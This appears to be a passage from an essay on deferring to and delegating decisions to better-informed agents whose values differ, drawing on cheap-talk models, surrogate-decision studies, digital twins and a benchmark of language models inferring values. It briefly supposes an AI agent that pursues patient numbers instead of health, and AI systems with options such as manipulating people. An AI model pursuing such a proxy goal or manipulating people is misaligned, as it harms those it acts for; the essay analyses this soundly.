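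Bennett holds that we can reasonably follow recommendations from people who don't share our values. A doctor who cares less than her patient about work can still find out how much it matters to the patient and take this into account. The patient needs reason to believe that the doctor has good grounds for thinking the treatment serves the *patient's* values, and shared values are one way to meet this condition. So Mara has a reason to prefer her friend's recommendation to that of a hydrologist who knows nothing about her, but not necessarily to that of a hydrologist who has asked what she values.

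Shared values aren't enough either. Bennett imagines someone during the Covid-19 pandemic who agrees with public health experts about the infection figures and the importance of a working health service. But this person thinks the experts' strategy for protecting the service will damage the economy and leave less money for health care later. Similarly, Mara might share her friend's values and accept her opinion of the river, yet doubt her judgment about whether a clinic can attract doctors. Total trust about the river isn't enough when the outcome also depends on recruiting doctors.

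One objection to the distinction is that experts' values also affect what they report as fact. When the evidence is incomplete, a hydrologist who says that a site is "safe" has decided how much risk of being wrong to accept. If she worries less than Mara does about floods, Mara may have reason to doubt even her factual statements. Bennett accepts that epistemic trust sometimes requires agreement about how much risk to accept. He replies that someone can agree with how experts handle uncertainty in their predictions and still reject their recommendations. Mara could reduce the problem by asking for a probability instead of a verdict, although the hydrologist's values may still have influenced how she calculated it.

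### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Suppose Mara has found someone whose opinion about the river is better than hers. She still has to decide what to do with her own reasons, such as the farmer's story and the damp she noticed in the church.

Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should *replace* your own reasons for belief. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. The main argument for it is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski and Joseph Raz have both used. If someone is right more often than you, you will be right most often by believing what she believes. Letting your own reasons change the answer risks making it worse.

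To test the argument, suppose the friend is right about 90 per cent of sites and Mara about 70 per cent. Suppose also that half the sites flood, and that each woman's errors are independent of the other's and equally common for sites that flood and sites that stay dry.

| | How often it happens | How often the friend is right when it does |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% | 0.63 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 95% |
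| They disagree | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% | 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 79% |

If Mara has to answer yes or no, the track-record argument is correct, because even when they disagree the friend is much more likely to be right. But Mara also needs to know how confident to be. If she ignored her own opinion, she would always be 90 per cent confident in the friend's answer, when she should be about 95 per cent confident if they agree and 79 per cent if they don't. When they disagree, this would change the decision of someone who would sell only if the chance were above 85 per cent.

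The result depends on Mara having evidence of her own. If the friend already knew about the farmer and the damp, and had weighed them properly, Mara would count them twice by adding them to the friend's opinion. For the same reason, she can usually adopt the opinion of a sober future self as it stands. Critics of preemptionism such as Jennifer Lackey hold the "total evidence" view, on which an expert's testimony is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. On this view, Mara can give her own reasons no extra weight when the friend's opinion already includes them.

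In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI systems that are more reliable than people in some domain, such as reading medical scans. Lange argues that the standard objections to preemptionism become stronger here, although the view might also seem more attractive because a system can have an excellent record and doesn't get tired. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered everything they know. It may show no hesitation to warn them of a mistake, and if it also influences what they read, they may not come across anyone who disagrees. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left without grounds for an opinion.

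Lange proposes that people should defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

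Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but when none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, much as a preemptionist would. The fourth condition makes the most difference, because it lets a user's own evidence count when the system may have missed it. If the inorganic being had studied every record of the river but had never heard the farmer's story, Mara could tell it the story and ask for a new estimate. Lange similarly suggests that users either prompt the system again or weigh its answer against their own reasons.

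To apply these conditions, people must know enough to notice when something is wrong. A doctor who has deferred to a system for years may no longer be able to recognise a scan the system wasn't designed for. Lange therefore thinks there is a reason, independent of any moral objection to deferring, to keep human experts in practice and in control. Lange expects few existing AI systems to qualify for default deference. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question unusual results.

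## How much difference in values better judgment can outweigh

Few of the people who might advise Mara share her values exactly, but people often let others decide for them anyway. Herrmann and colleagues mention investors who use a financial adviser despite not wanting to pay the fees, and patients who rely on a doctor despite wanting more time spent on their case. The adviser and the doctor know enough to make up for wanting something different from their clients and patients. Economists have a simple model of how large a difference such knowledge can make up for.

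### An engineer who builds too high

Suppose Mara has decided to build the clinic and must choose how high to raise its floor above the ground. If the floor is too low, the river will get in, and if it is too high, she will waste money and patients will have to climb steps. The right height, θ, is between 0 and 1 metre, and as far as Mara knows, every height in that range is equally likely. Her loss from a mistake is the square of its size in metres, so an error of 10 centimetres gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 20 centimetres gives a loss of 0.04.

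An engineer has surveyed the site and knows θ exactly. He wants what Mara wants, except that he worries more about floods, so he would always build b metres higher than she would. We call b his bias.

If Mara decides alone, she should choose the middle of the range, 0.5. Her squared error, (0.5 − θ)², then averages 1/12, or about 0.083, over all the possible heights. If she lets the engineer decide, he will choose θ + b, so the squared error will always be b². Delegating is therefore better if b is less than about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. Mara should let the engineer decide even if he adds 20 centimetres, because her own guess could be wrong by as much as 50.

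The less Mara knows about the right height, the more bias she can accept. If the right height could be anything up to 2 metres, she could accept a bias of up to 58 centimetres. If she knew whether θ was above or below half a metre, her expected loss from deciding alone would be only about 0.021, and she could accept a bias of no more than 14 centimetres.

If the engineer doesn't know θ exactly either, the expected loss from delegating to him is b² plus the average squared error of his best estimate. If Mara's friend, who has no bias, knew only which half of the range θ is in, the expected loss from letting the friend decide would be 0.021. With an engineer who knew θ but had a bias of 10 centimetres, it would be 0.01. So someone with exactly your values can be a worse delegate than someone with different values who knows more.

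These figures assume that large mistakes are disproportionately bad. If the loss were just the size of the mistake, it would average 0.25 for deciding alone and b for delegating, so the limit would be 25 centimetres instead of 29. The assumption that the engineer's wishes depend on θ matters much more. A builder who is paid by the cubic metre of concrete might want the floor at 1 metre regardless of the river. Under the original assumption about large mistakes, leaving the decision to him would give an average loss of about 0.33, far more than guessing, even if he knew θ perfectly, because he wouldn't use what he knew.

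### Why advice becomes vague

Mara could instead ask the engineer for the right height and make the decision herself. If he answered honestly, she would lose nothing, however large his bias. But he might say whatever would get him the floor he wants. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much such an adviser can communicate to someone who knows what he wants.

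Suppose b is 0.1. If Mara believed any figure the engineer gave her, he would add 10 centimetres to the true one. If she expected this and subtracted 10, he would add 20. No rule for correcting his figure would work, because he would allow for it in advance.

He can still tell her something if he is less precise. Suppose he says only whether θ is below or above 30 centimetres. If he says "below", Mara should choose 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she should choose 65. He then has no reason to lie. When θ is 20 he wants a floor at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65. When θ is 40 he wants 50, which is closer to 65. When θ is exactly 30 he wants 40, which is equally far from both.

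If they divided the range at 50 centimetres instead, Mara would choose 25 or 75. When θ was 45, the engineer would want 55, which is closer to 75 than to 25, so he would say "above" when the truth was "below". The upper range has to be longer than the lower one so that saying "above" will sometimes give him a floor that is too high even for him.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in all such advice, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In Mara's case, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer ranges fit between 0 and 1 as the bias grows. An engineer with a bias of 1 centimetre can distinguish seven ranges, one with a bias of 5 centimetres can distinguish three, and one with a bias of 25 centimetres or more can tell Mara nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the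 original proof that such arrangements exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

Mara and the engineer could also settle into an arrangement with fewer ranges, or one in which she ignores him and he has no reason to say anything informative. But under some further assumptions, both would prefer the arrangement with the most ranges if they had to choose before he surveyed the site. Crawford and Sobel also showed that under that arrangement, the listener does better when the adviser's preferences are closer to her own.

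The table gives Mara's expected cost for different biases, assuming the most informative advice possible.

| The engineer's bias in metres | Mara decides alone | Mara decides after hearing his advice | The engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

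If the engineer has no bias, he can give Mara the exact height and she has no reason to doubt him, so it doesn't matter which of them decides. Once their values differ, delegating is better than asking for advice, until the bias is so large that she should ignore him altogether. If Mara keeps the decision, she removes the bias but loses most of the detail in what he knows.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds well beyond the example. A principal prefers delegating to hearing advice as long as her conflict with the agent isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe delegation in Dessein's model as a way to avoid losing information in communication. In exchange, the principal gives up control.

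The result depends on the engineer being strategic. If an adviser shared few of Mara's values but always told her the truth, she would do better to take the advice and decide for herself than to delegate. The result also depends on Mara keeping her word and letting the engineer's choice stand. If he chooses 55 centimetres and she knows his bias is 10, she can work out that θ is 45 and will want to lower the floor. If he expects her to do that, he will choose a higher figure, and she will again learn nothing from his figures.

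### Limits on what the agent may choose

Mara could also give up only part of the decision by letting the engineer choose any height up to a ceiling. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this kind of limited delegation. The best ceiling for Mara is 1 − b. If the bias is 0.1, she should forbid anything above 90 centimetres, which lowers her expected loss from 0.010 to about 0.009.

A ceiling helps more when the bias is larger. With a bias of 0.3 metres, unlimited delegation is slightly worse than guessing, but a ceiling of 70 centimetres reduces the loss to 0.054. With the right ceiling, giving the engineer some freedom is worthwhile as long as his bias is less than half a metre. The ceiling works because it restricts him only when θ is high, and Mara then already has a good idea of what θ is.

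Dessein found that keeping a veto as a safeguard typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict with the agent is extreme. An engineer who expects Mara to reject some plans will propose ones he thinks she will accept, so she will learn less about the site from his proposals.

Dessein also identified cases in which the principal does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.25, so that he can tell Mara nothing useful. Her cousin worries about floods half as much as the engineer does and would build 12.5 centimetres too high. The engineer's preferences are close enough to the cousin's that he can usefully tell the cousin whether θ is below or above 25 centimetres. If the cousin decides using that advice, Mara's expected loss is 0.052, compared with 0.063 if the engineer decides. Letting the engineer decide with a ceiling of 75 centimetres would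 reduce her expected loss further, to 0.042, but Mara may not be able to enforce a ceiling.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

Political scientists study similar questions about how legislatures delegate decisions to government agencies. According to the *ally principle*, a principal should prefer agents whose aims are closest to her own and give them more discretion. The engineer's best ceiling fits this principle, since it rises towards 1 metre as his bias falls towards zero.

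*The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) explains that choosing an agent and deciding how much freedom to give one are separate problems. John Huber and Nolan McCarty found that when agencies have little capacity to carry out policy, a legislature may want to give more discretion to an agency whose aims are further from its own. But if the legislature could choose between agencies, it would still pick the one whose aims are closest.

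In the standard models, the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims. Jo reports that Bendor and Meirowitz found the principle can fail if some agents are more capable than others, or if they aren't fully informed. The friend who knows only which half of the range θ is in illustrates the first exception. In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Bendor and Meirowitz argue more generally that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on how strongly people dislike risk, but that surprisingly many depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. If Mara knew exactly how well one familiar design would work, for example, she would have less to gain from the engineer's knowledge.

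The principle can fail when agents aren't fully informed, partly because finding things out takes effort. As before, selling the house is worth 10 to Mara if the clinic survives and 0 if it doesn't, and keeping the house is worth 6. Suppose she and two possible delegates all think the clinic has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. A survey would show whether it will survive, but the delegate she chooses would have to carry it out, and would count the time and trouble as a loss of 0.7.

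| | Mara's values | Slightly different values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the house | 6 | 8 |
| Value of selling without a survey | 9 | 9 |
| Value of deciding after a survey | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 |
| Gain from the survey | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Does the delegate carry out the survey? | No | Yes |

The delegate with Mara's values will sell the house without a survey, which is worth 9 to her. The other delegate cares more about her keeping her home, so he is less sure that selling is right and will do the survey. Once he has the result, he will make the same choice Mara would, which is worth 9.6 to her. But if Mara counted his trouble as her own, she would agree with the first delegate that the survey wasn't worth doing.

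Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study agents who have to pay for information, in a model closer to the floor example. They find that, under certain conditions on the cost, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. Besides capping high decisions, the principal now does best to forbid a range of decisions around the one the agent would favour if he learned nothing. If Mara rules out the height an engineer would choose without surveying the site, he has more reason to find out whether the floor should be higher or lower. Ball and Gao note that this can lead to decisions that are worse for both principal and agent, as it would if the survey showed that a forbidden height was the right one.

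Delegating has another disadvantage if the expert chooses what to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert and a decision maker whose aims partly agree. If the expert will make the decision himself, he learns only what he needs to pursue his own aims. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision maker will discount information gathered for that purpose, and the paper describes situations in which he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to them both. Advice doesn't have this advantage if he knows everything from the start.

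Jo adds that principals often delegate to organisations, which may not act as a single agent with one set of aims. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes a first decision, and a boss can change it with some effort. Suppose Mara wants the floor at 50 centimetres and hires a firm where an assistant, who would prefer 80 centimetres, draws up the plans and a manager can revise them. The manager dislikes revising the plans as much as having the floor 20 centimetres away from where the manager wants it.

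If the manager wants exactly what Mara wants, the assistant will draw up plans for 70 centimetres, because the manager won't think it worth revising them. If the manager wants the floor at 30, the assistant can't go higher than 50, which is what Mara wants. So she does better with a manager who disagrees with her. A manager with her values would be the best choice only if revising the plans cost nothing, or if the assistant shared her values too.

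The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. As Jo explains, researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so most of them test the principle indirectly, by asking whether US legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. They assume that a united government can more easily appoint people who agree with it. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government in the decades after the Second World War. Craig Volden studied how states ran a welfare programme between 1935 and 1996 and found no such connection.

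### Handing over every decision or one kind of decision

The engineer chooses only the height of a floor. If Mara wanted to hand over all her decisions, her values and the agent's would have to be much closer. As we saw, when an agent shares her values, she should be willing to let it make all her decisions only if she totally trusts its judgment. Herrmann and colleagues prove a related theorem about agents whose values may differ from the principal's.

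Suppose Mara learned everything about an agent's beliefs and values. According to the theorem, she should be willing to let it make every decision only if, whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the agent would prefer it too. She would also have to agree with the agent about which events are more likely than others, except that she could think two events equally likely when the agent did not.

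To see why, suppose an agent with particular beliefs and values would sell the house, but Mara, after learning that the agent has them, would prefer to keep it. We can construct a decision in which the agent chooses between selling and keeping if it has those beliefs and values, and in which nothing is at stake if it doesn't. Mara would rather make this decision herself, so there is at least one decision she shouldn't hand over. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the available acts are varied enough to construct such decisions.

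An artificial decision of this kind might never come up. If Mara knows what sort of decision she is handing over, she can ignore disagreements that won't affect it. The cautious hydrologist would sell the house only if the clinic's chance of surviving were above 77 per cent, while Mara would sell if it were above 60 per cent. If the hydrologist is certain to be either 90 or 10 per cent confident after reading the river records, she and Mara will agree about whether to sell in both cases.

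Now suppose the records could also leave the hydrologist 70 per cent confident, in which case Mara would want to sell and the hydrologist would not. Mara expects the hydrologist's estimate to be 90 per cent with probability 0.45, 70 per cent with probability 0.1, and 10 per cent with probability 0.45. Because she trusts whatever estimate the hydrologist reaches, her own estimate of the clinic's chances is 52 per cent.

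| Who decides | What she does | Expected value to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, without the records | Keeps the house | 6 |
| The hydrologist | Sells only if her estimate is 90 per cent | 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 × 6 = 7.35 |
| A value twin with the hydrologist's knowledge | Sells if her estimate is 90 or 70 per cent | 0.45 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.45 × 6 = 7.45 |

The hydrologist's knowledge benefits Mara far more than the difference in their values harms her. But the harm could outweigh the benefit if Mara expected estimates of 70 per cent much more often. Suppose the three probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Mara's own estimate would then be 66 per cent, so without the records she would sell the house, and selling would be worth 6.6 to her. Letting the hydrologist decide would be worth only 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3, because the hydrologist would usually keep the house. A reckless hydrologist, who would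 sell at 40 per cent, could do similar harm if the records often left her about 50 per cent confident.

### A box with three possible contents

Herrmann and colleagues give another example in which an expert with different values is worse than no expert. Alice can open a box that contains a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. The box is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 on average, so she will open it if she decides for herself.

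Before deciding for Alice, Bob learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he rules out 8, the box is worth (−5 + 3)/2 = −1 on average. If Bob shared Alice's values, he would then leave it shut, but he would open it if he ruled out −5 or 3. Over the six equally likely combinations of what the box contains and what he rules out, Alice would receive −5 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 8 + 8 = 14 in total, or 14/6 ≈ 2.33 on average. So Bob's extra knowledge would be worth about 0.33 to her.

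But suppose Bob also likes or dislikes opening boxes, so that opening the box is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. If it is worth 4 more, he always opens it, because even a box worth −1 to Alice is worth 3 to him. Alice then receives 2 on average, the same as she would have had without him. If it is worth 3 less, he opens the box only when he has ruled out −5, and she receives 11/6 ≈ 1.83.

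The average of the two is 23/12 ≈ 1.92, so Alice would do slightly better to decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that she shouldn't delegate, though their printed total leaves out two of the gains in their table of outcomes.

Bob's taste harms Alice only if it is fairly strong. If opening the box were worth up to 1 more or up to 1.5 less to him than to her, he would still make the same choices as someone with her values, apart from possible ties at those limits. The engineer, by contrast, can choose any height, so even a small bias changes the floor he builds.

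Bob's biases make him a poor delegate when he knows only one value that isn't in the box, but Alice would do better to delegate to him if he could see inside before deciding. If opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to Alice, he will open it when it contains 3 or 8 but not when it contains −5, because that would still be worth −1 to him. Alice then receives 11/3 ≈ 3.67 on average, the most that anyone could get for her. If opening is worth 3 less to him, a box containing 3 is worth nothing to him and he may leave it shut. Even if he always leaves it shut, Alice receives 8/3 ≈ 2.67 on average, which is more than she would get alone.

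### Agents who face different problems

In all these examples the agent makes the same decision the principal would have made. But agents can also differ in *reach*, the range of options and decision problems open to them. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement her client could not have obtained, and someone with no better judgment than Mara might know people who own drier land.

Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of reach with another set of boxes. Alice and Bob now have the same values and beliefs, but Alice may come across any of three boxes, while Bob may come across any of those three or two others. Each of them is equally likely to come across any box within their reach, and leaving a box shut has a value of zero.

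| Possible payoffs | Average payoff if opened | Value to someone who decides well | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | 0, because it stays shut | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | Bob |

If Alice decides for herself, she can expect (2 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. If she delegates to Bob, she can expect (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9, although he is no wiser than she is and wants exactly the same things.

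Alice can therefore accept some difference in values. If Bob wanted a fee of 1, she would still gain about 0.23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could even benefit from an agent who wanted the worst possible outcome for her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best option. Such an agent would be a good delegate only because he had no way to harm her.

Greater reach can also make the results of delegating worse. Suppose Bob's access to more boxes also draws him into a dispute one time in six, and his best option then is to lose 12. Alice's expected payoff from delegating to him would be (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5 − 12)/6 ≈ −0.42. She would do better to decide for herself, even though Bob shares her values and makes the best choice in every situation he meets.

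Herrmann and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems, which may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, and may face situations that people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. If a system's values also differ from its principal's, the extra options can make a harmless difference harmful. The inorganic being might care slightly less than Mara does about the old houses along the river. She might never notice while it was only choosing between two empty sites for the clinic, but if it could also move the river, she might lose the houses.

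## How anyone could know that the values are shared

The examples so far specify each agent's values. In practice, Mara has to infer them from what an agent says and does, and agents with different values may say and do the same things.

### Ten decisions alike and an eleventh apart

Suppose the inorganic being has spent a year running a clinic in the next valley, and Mara looks at ten of its decisions, including hiring a second nurse, opening on Saturdays and paying for a bus from the outlying farms. She would have made the same choice every time. She wants people to be healthy. The being may want that too, or it may just want the clinic to treat as many patients as possible. All ten decisions helped ill people get treatment, so they served both aims.

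The eleventh decision is whether to spend spare money on another consulting room or on cleaning the wells, which cause half the illness in the valley. Mara would clean the wells. An agent that wanted as many patients as possible would build the room, because clean wells would leave it with fewer people to treat.

We can calculate how much the first ten decisions should have told her. Suppose she began with three equally likely ideas about the being.

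| What guides the being | Probability at first | Chance of ten matches with Mara | Probability after ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health of the valley | 33.3% | 1 | 49.98% |
| The number of patients | 33.3% | 1 | 49.98% |
| Tossing a coin | 33.3% | 1/1,024 | 0.05% |

The matches almost rule out the coin, but neither they nor a thousand more decisions of the same kind would help Mara choose between the other two ideas. She can't be more than 50 per cent confident that the being shares her values until it faces a decision like the one about the wells. An agent with greater reach than hers will face more decisions of kinds she has never seen it make.

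If the friend had made the same ten decisions, Mara could be more confident, but mostly because of what she knew already. Few people who grew up in the valley care about patient numbers for their own sake, so she might have started with odds of nine to one in favour of health, and the ten decisions would leave those odds unchanged. She wouldn't need to see any of the duplicate's decisions, because she knows how the machine works and therefore knows that the duplicate woke up with her values. An agent's origin can therefore be a reason to trust it even if it isn't Mara, although that reason weakens as the duplicate has experiences of its own.

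Agents can also care about the same things but weigh them differently. Suppose Mara would let a builder demolish one old house if this allowed the clinic to treat at least five more people a year. The being has refused to demolish a house for one extra patient and agreed to do it for ten, as she would have. Its threshold could be anywhere from two to ten. A hundred more offers of one or ten patients would not distinguish Mara from an agent with a threshold of two, but an offer of three would.

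A difference in beliefs can also hide a difference in values. Suppose Mara would sell the house if the clinic had at least a 60 per cent chance of surviving, while the cautious hydrologist would require 77 per cent. If Mara puts the chance at 65 per cent and the hydrologist puts it at 80, they both favour selling. If they then compare their evidence and settle on 70, they will disagree about selling, because 70 is high enough for Mara but not for the hydrologist.

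### How well people know those close to them

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. To find out how well relatives do this, researchers ask a patient and a relative separately about imagined cases. In one case, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

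*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100. It includes two studies from the 1990s in which discussion seemed to help. In one of them, surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher made better predictions than those who hadn't.

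These percentages don't show how much surrogates know about the particular patient, because a surrogate can often be right by assuming that the patient wants what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 pairs, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Five patients would have refused it, and only one of their surrogates predicted this.

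Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect if the two people's answers were unrelated:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as would be expected by chance. In the example, patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951. The observed agreement was 0.960, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18. For a question about joining one type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

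Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than the review's 68 per cent, probably because these cases were easier. On average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a simple summary of public opinion. They may still know something about the patient, since they may be right about some unusual patients and wrong about some ordinary ones.

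People also overestimate how well they know each other. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland who had answered questions about their own and their partner's end-of-life wishes. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent gave exactly the right answer. People who felt confident tended to be more accurate, but 42 per cent of them were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner.

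According to Meier and colleagues, surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. This would work very well if the surrogate and patient had the same values, because the surrogate could find out what the patient wanted by asking what she herself would want. But it feels just as reliable to the surrogate when their values differ, so her sense of knowing the answer isn't good evidence that the values match.

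In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) suggest that surrogates who understand a patient's wishes may still make some wrong predictions because their attitudes to risk differ from the patient's. A husband might know that his wife dreads being dependent on others, and still accept a higher risk of it for her than she would accept herself.

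The right answer is also hard to establish. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their own preferences in unpredictable ways. A surrogate who knew exactly what a patient wanted last year might be wrong about what she wants now. The same paper says that surrogates predict no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 68 per cent in the 2006 review, though it fits some of the kappa figures from the stroke study. As *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out, once patients can no longer decide for themselves, nobody can check a prediction against what they would now choose.

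### Software models of particular people

In this field, a "digital twin" is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and answers questions as that person would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* is part of a debate about using personalised predictions in medicine, and about whether patients would want software to speak for them.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a set of answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. A small OpenAI model that was given one person's answers predicted that person's responses in 17 other tasks with an average accuracy of about 72 per cent. When the same participants repeated the tasks, their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of about 82 per cent, so the model's accuracy was 88 per cent of theirs.

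A high accuracy score might not mean that a digital twin is a close likeness. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given a person's full record scored 0.748 for accuracy and twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference. Random answers scored 0.629. A twin of Mara might score well just by giving the usual answers of women of her age and education.

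The study also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That corresponds to only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Twins with the full record did better than the demographic ones, so the extra information helped. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

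In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. With people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the average, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Personality traits such as extraversion aren't values, but an agent that inferred values this way would be least reliable for people with unusual values.

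The table compares predictions based on knowledge of an individual with simpler methods.

| Study | With knowledge of the individual | With a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke study, drug or no treatment | 96% (surrogates) | 97.5% (assuming everyone wants the drug) |
| Shalowitz and colleagues | 78.4% (surrogates) | 78.5% (one rule for everybody) |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | 0.748 (full record) | 0.746 (demographic facts only) |

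If Mara wanted to know whether an agent had learned *her* values, she should ask it about cases where she and her neighbours disagree. Its agreement with her about things nearly everyone wants would be weak evidence.

### Learning values from choices

An agent that learns from someone's choices must in turn infer that person's values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understood why the patient chose them would recommend any doctor who explained things well, but one that had noticed only the coincidence would recommend family doctors, even those who explained things badly.

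The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It first shows a language model a series of choices in which a user always prefers the option that reflects a particular value and has a particular surface feature. The model then has to predict the user's choice when one option reflects the value and the other has the feature.

| | First option | Second option | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
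| Examples | Avoids harm, in formal language | Promotes justice, in informal language | The first, every time |
| Test | Avoids harm, in informal language | Promotes justice, in formal language | The model must predict it |

The values included duties such as keeping faith and making amends, and broader concerns such as security and tradition. The surface features were preferences that human raters had judged shallow. The researchers combined the values and preferences into 400 cases across eight areas of life, including healthcare and finance, and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

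The models predicted that the user would follow the value in 30 per cent of tests, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. All nine models scored below 50 per cent, and in three of the five pairs that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Results varied by value, from well under 30 per cent for some to 51 per cent for tradition.

Showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. This isn't surprising, because every example fits both explanations equally well, as the being's first ten decisions did. The tests therefore show which explanation the models favour when the evidence fits both. Favouring the surface feature wasn't strictly a mistake, since a user might really care most about formal language, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They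 also call the perfect overlap between value and surface feature a worst case, because in real life the two don't always occur together.

When the researchers told the models to go by the deeper value, the rate rose only to 33 per cent, which is harder to excuse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on surface features. Yet the models could accurately match each option to its value when told which values the options embodied. They seem to have had more trouble working out which value explained a series of choices than recognising a named value.

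Di Cursi and colleagues found something similar with personality. When they gave the models a person's scores directly instead of the posts, GPT-4 in particular could turn them into consistent answers. In both studies, the main difficulty seems to be inferring what a person is like from what she has done or written. But developers have since released much more capable models, which may be better at this. In the benchmark's checks, human volunteers predicted the intended choice 91 per cent of the time, but only after the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so the checks don't show how well people would infer it themselves.

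### Trusting people who seem alike

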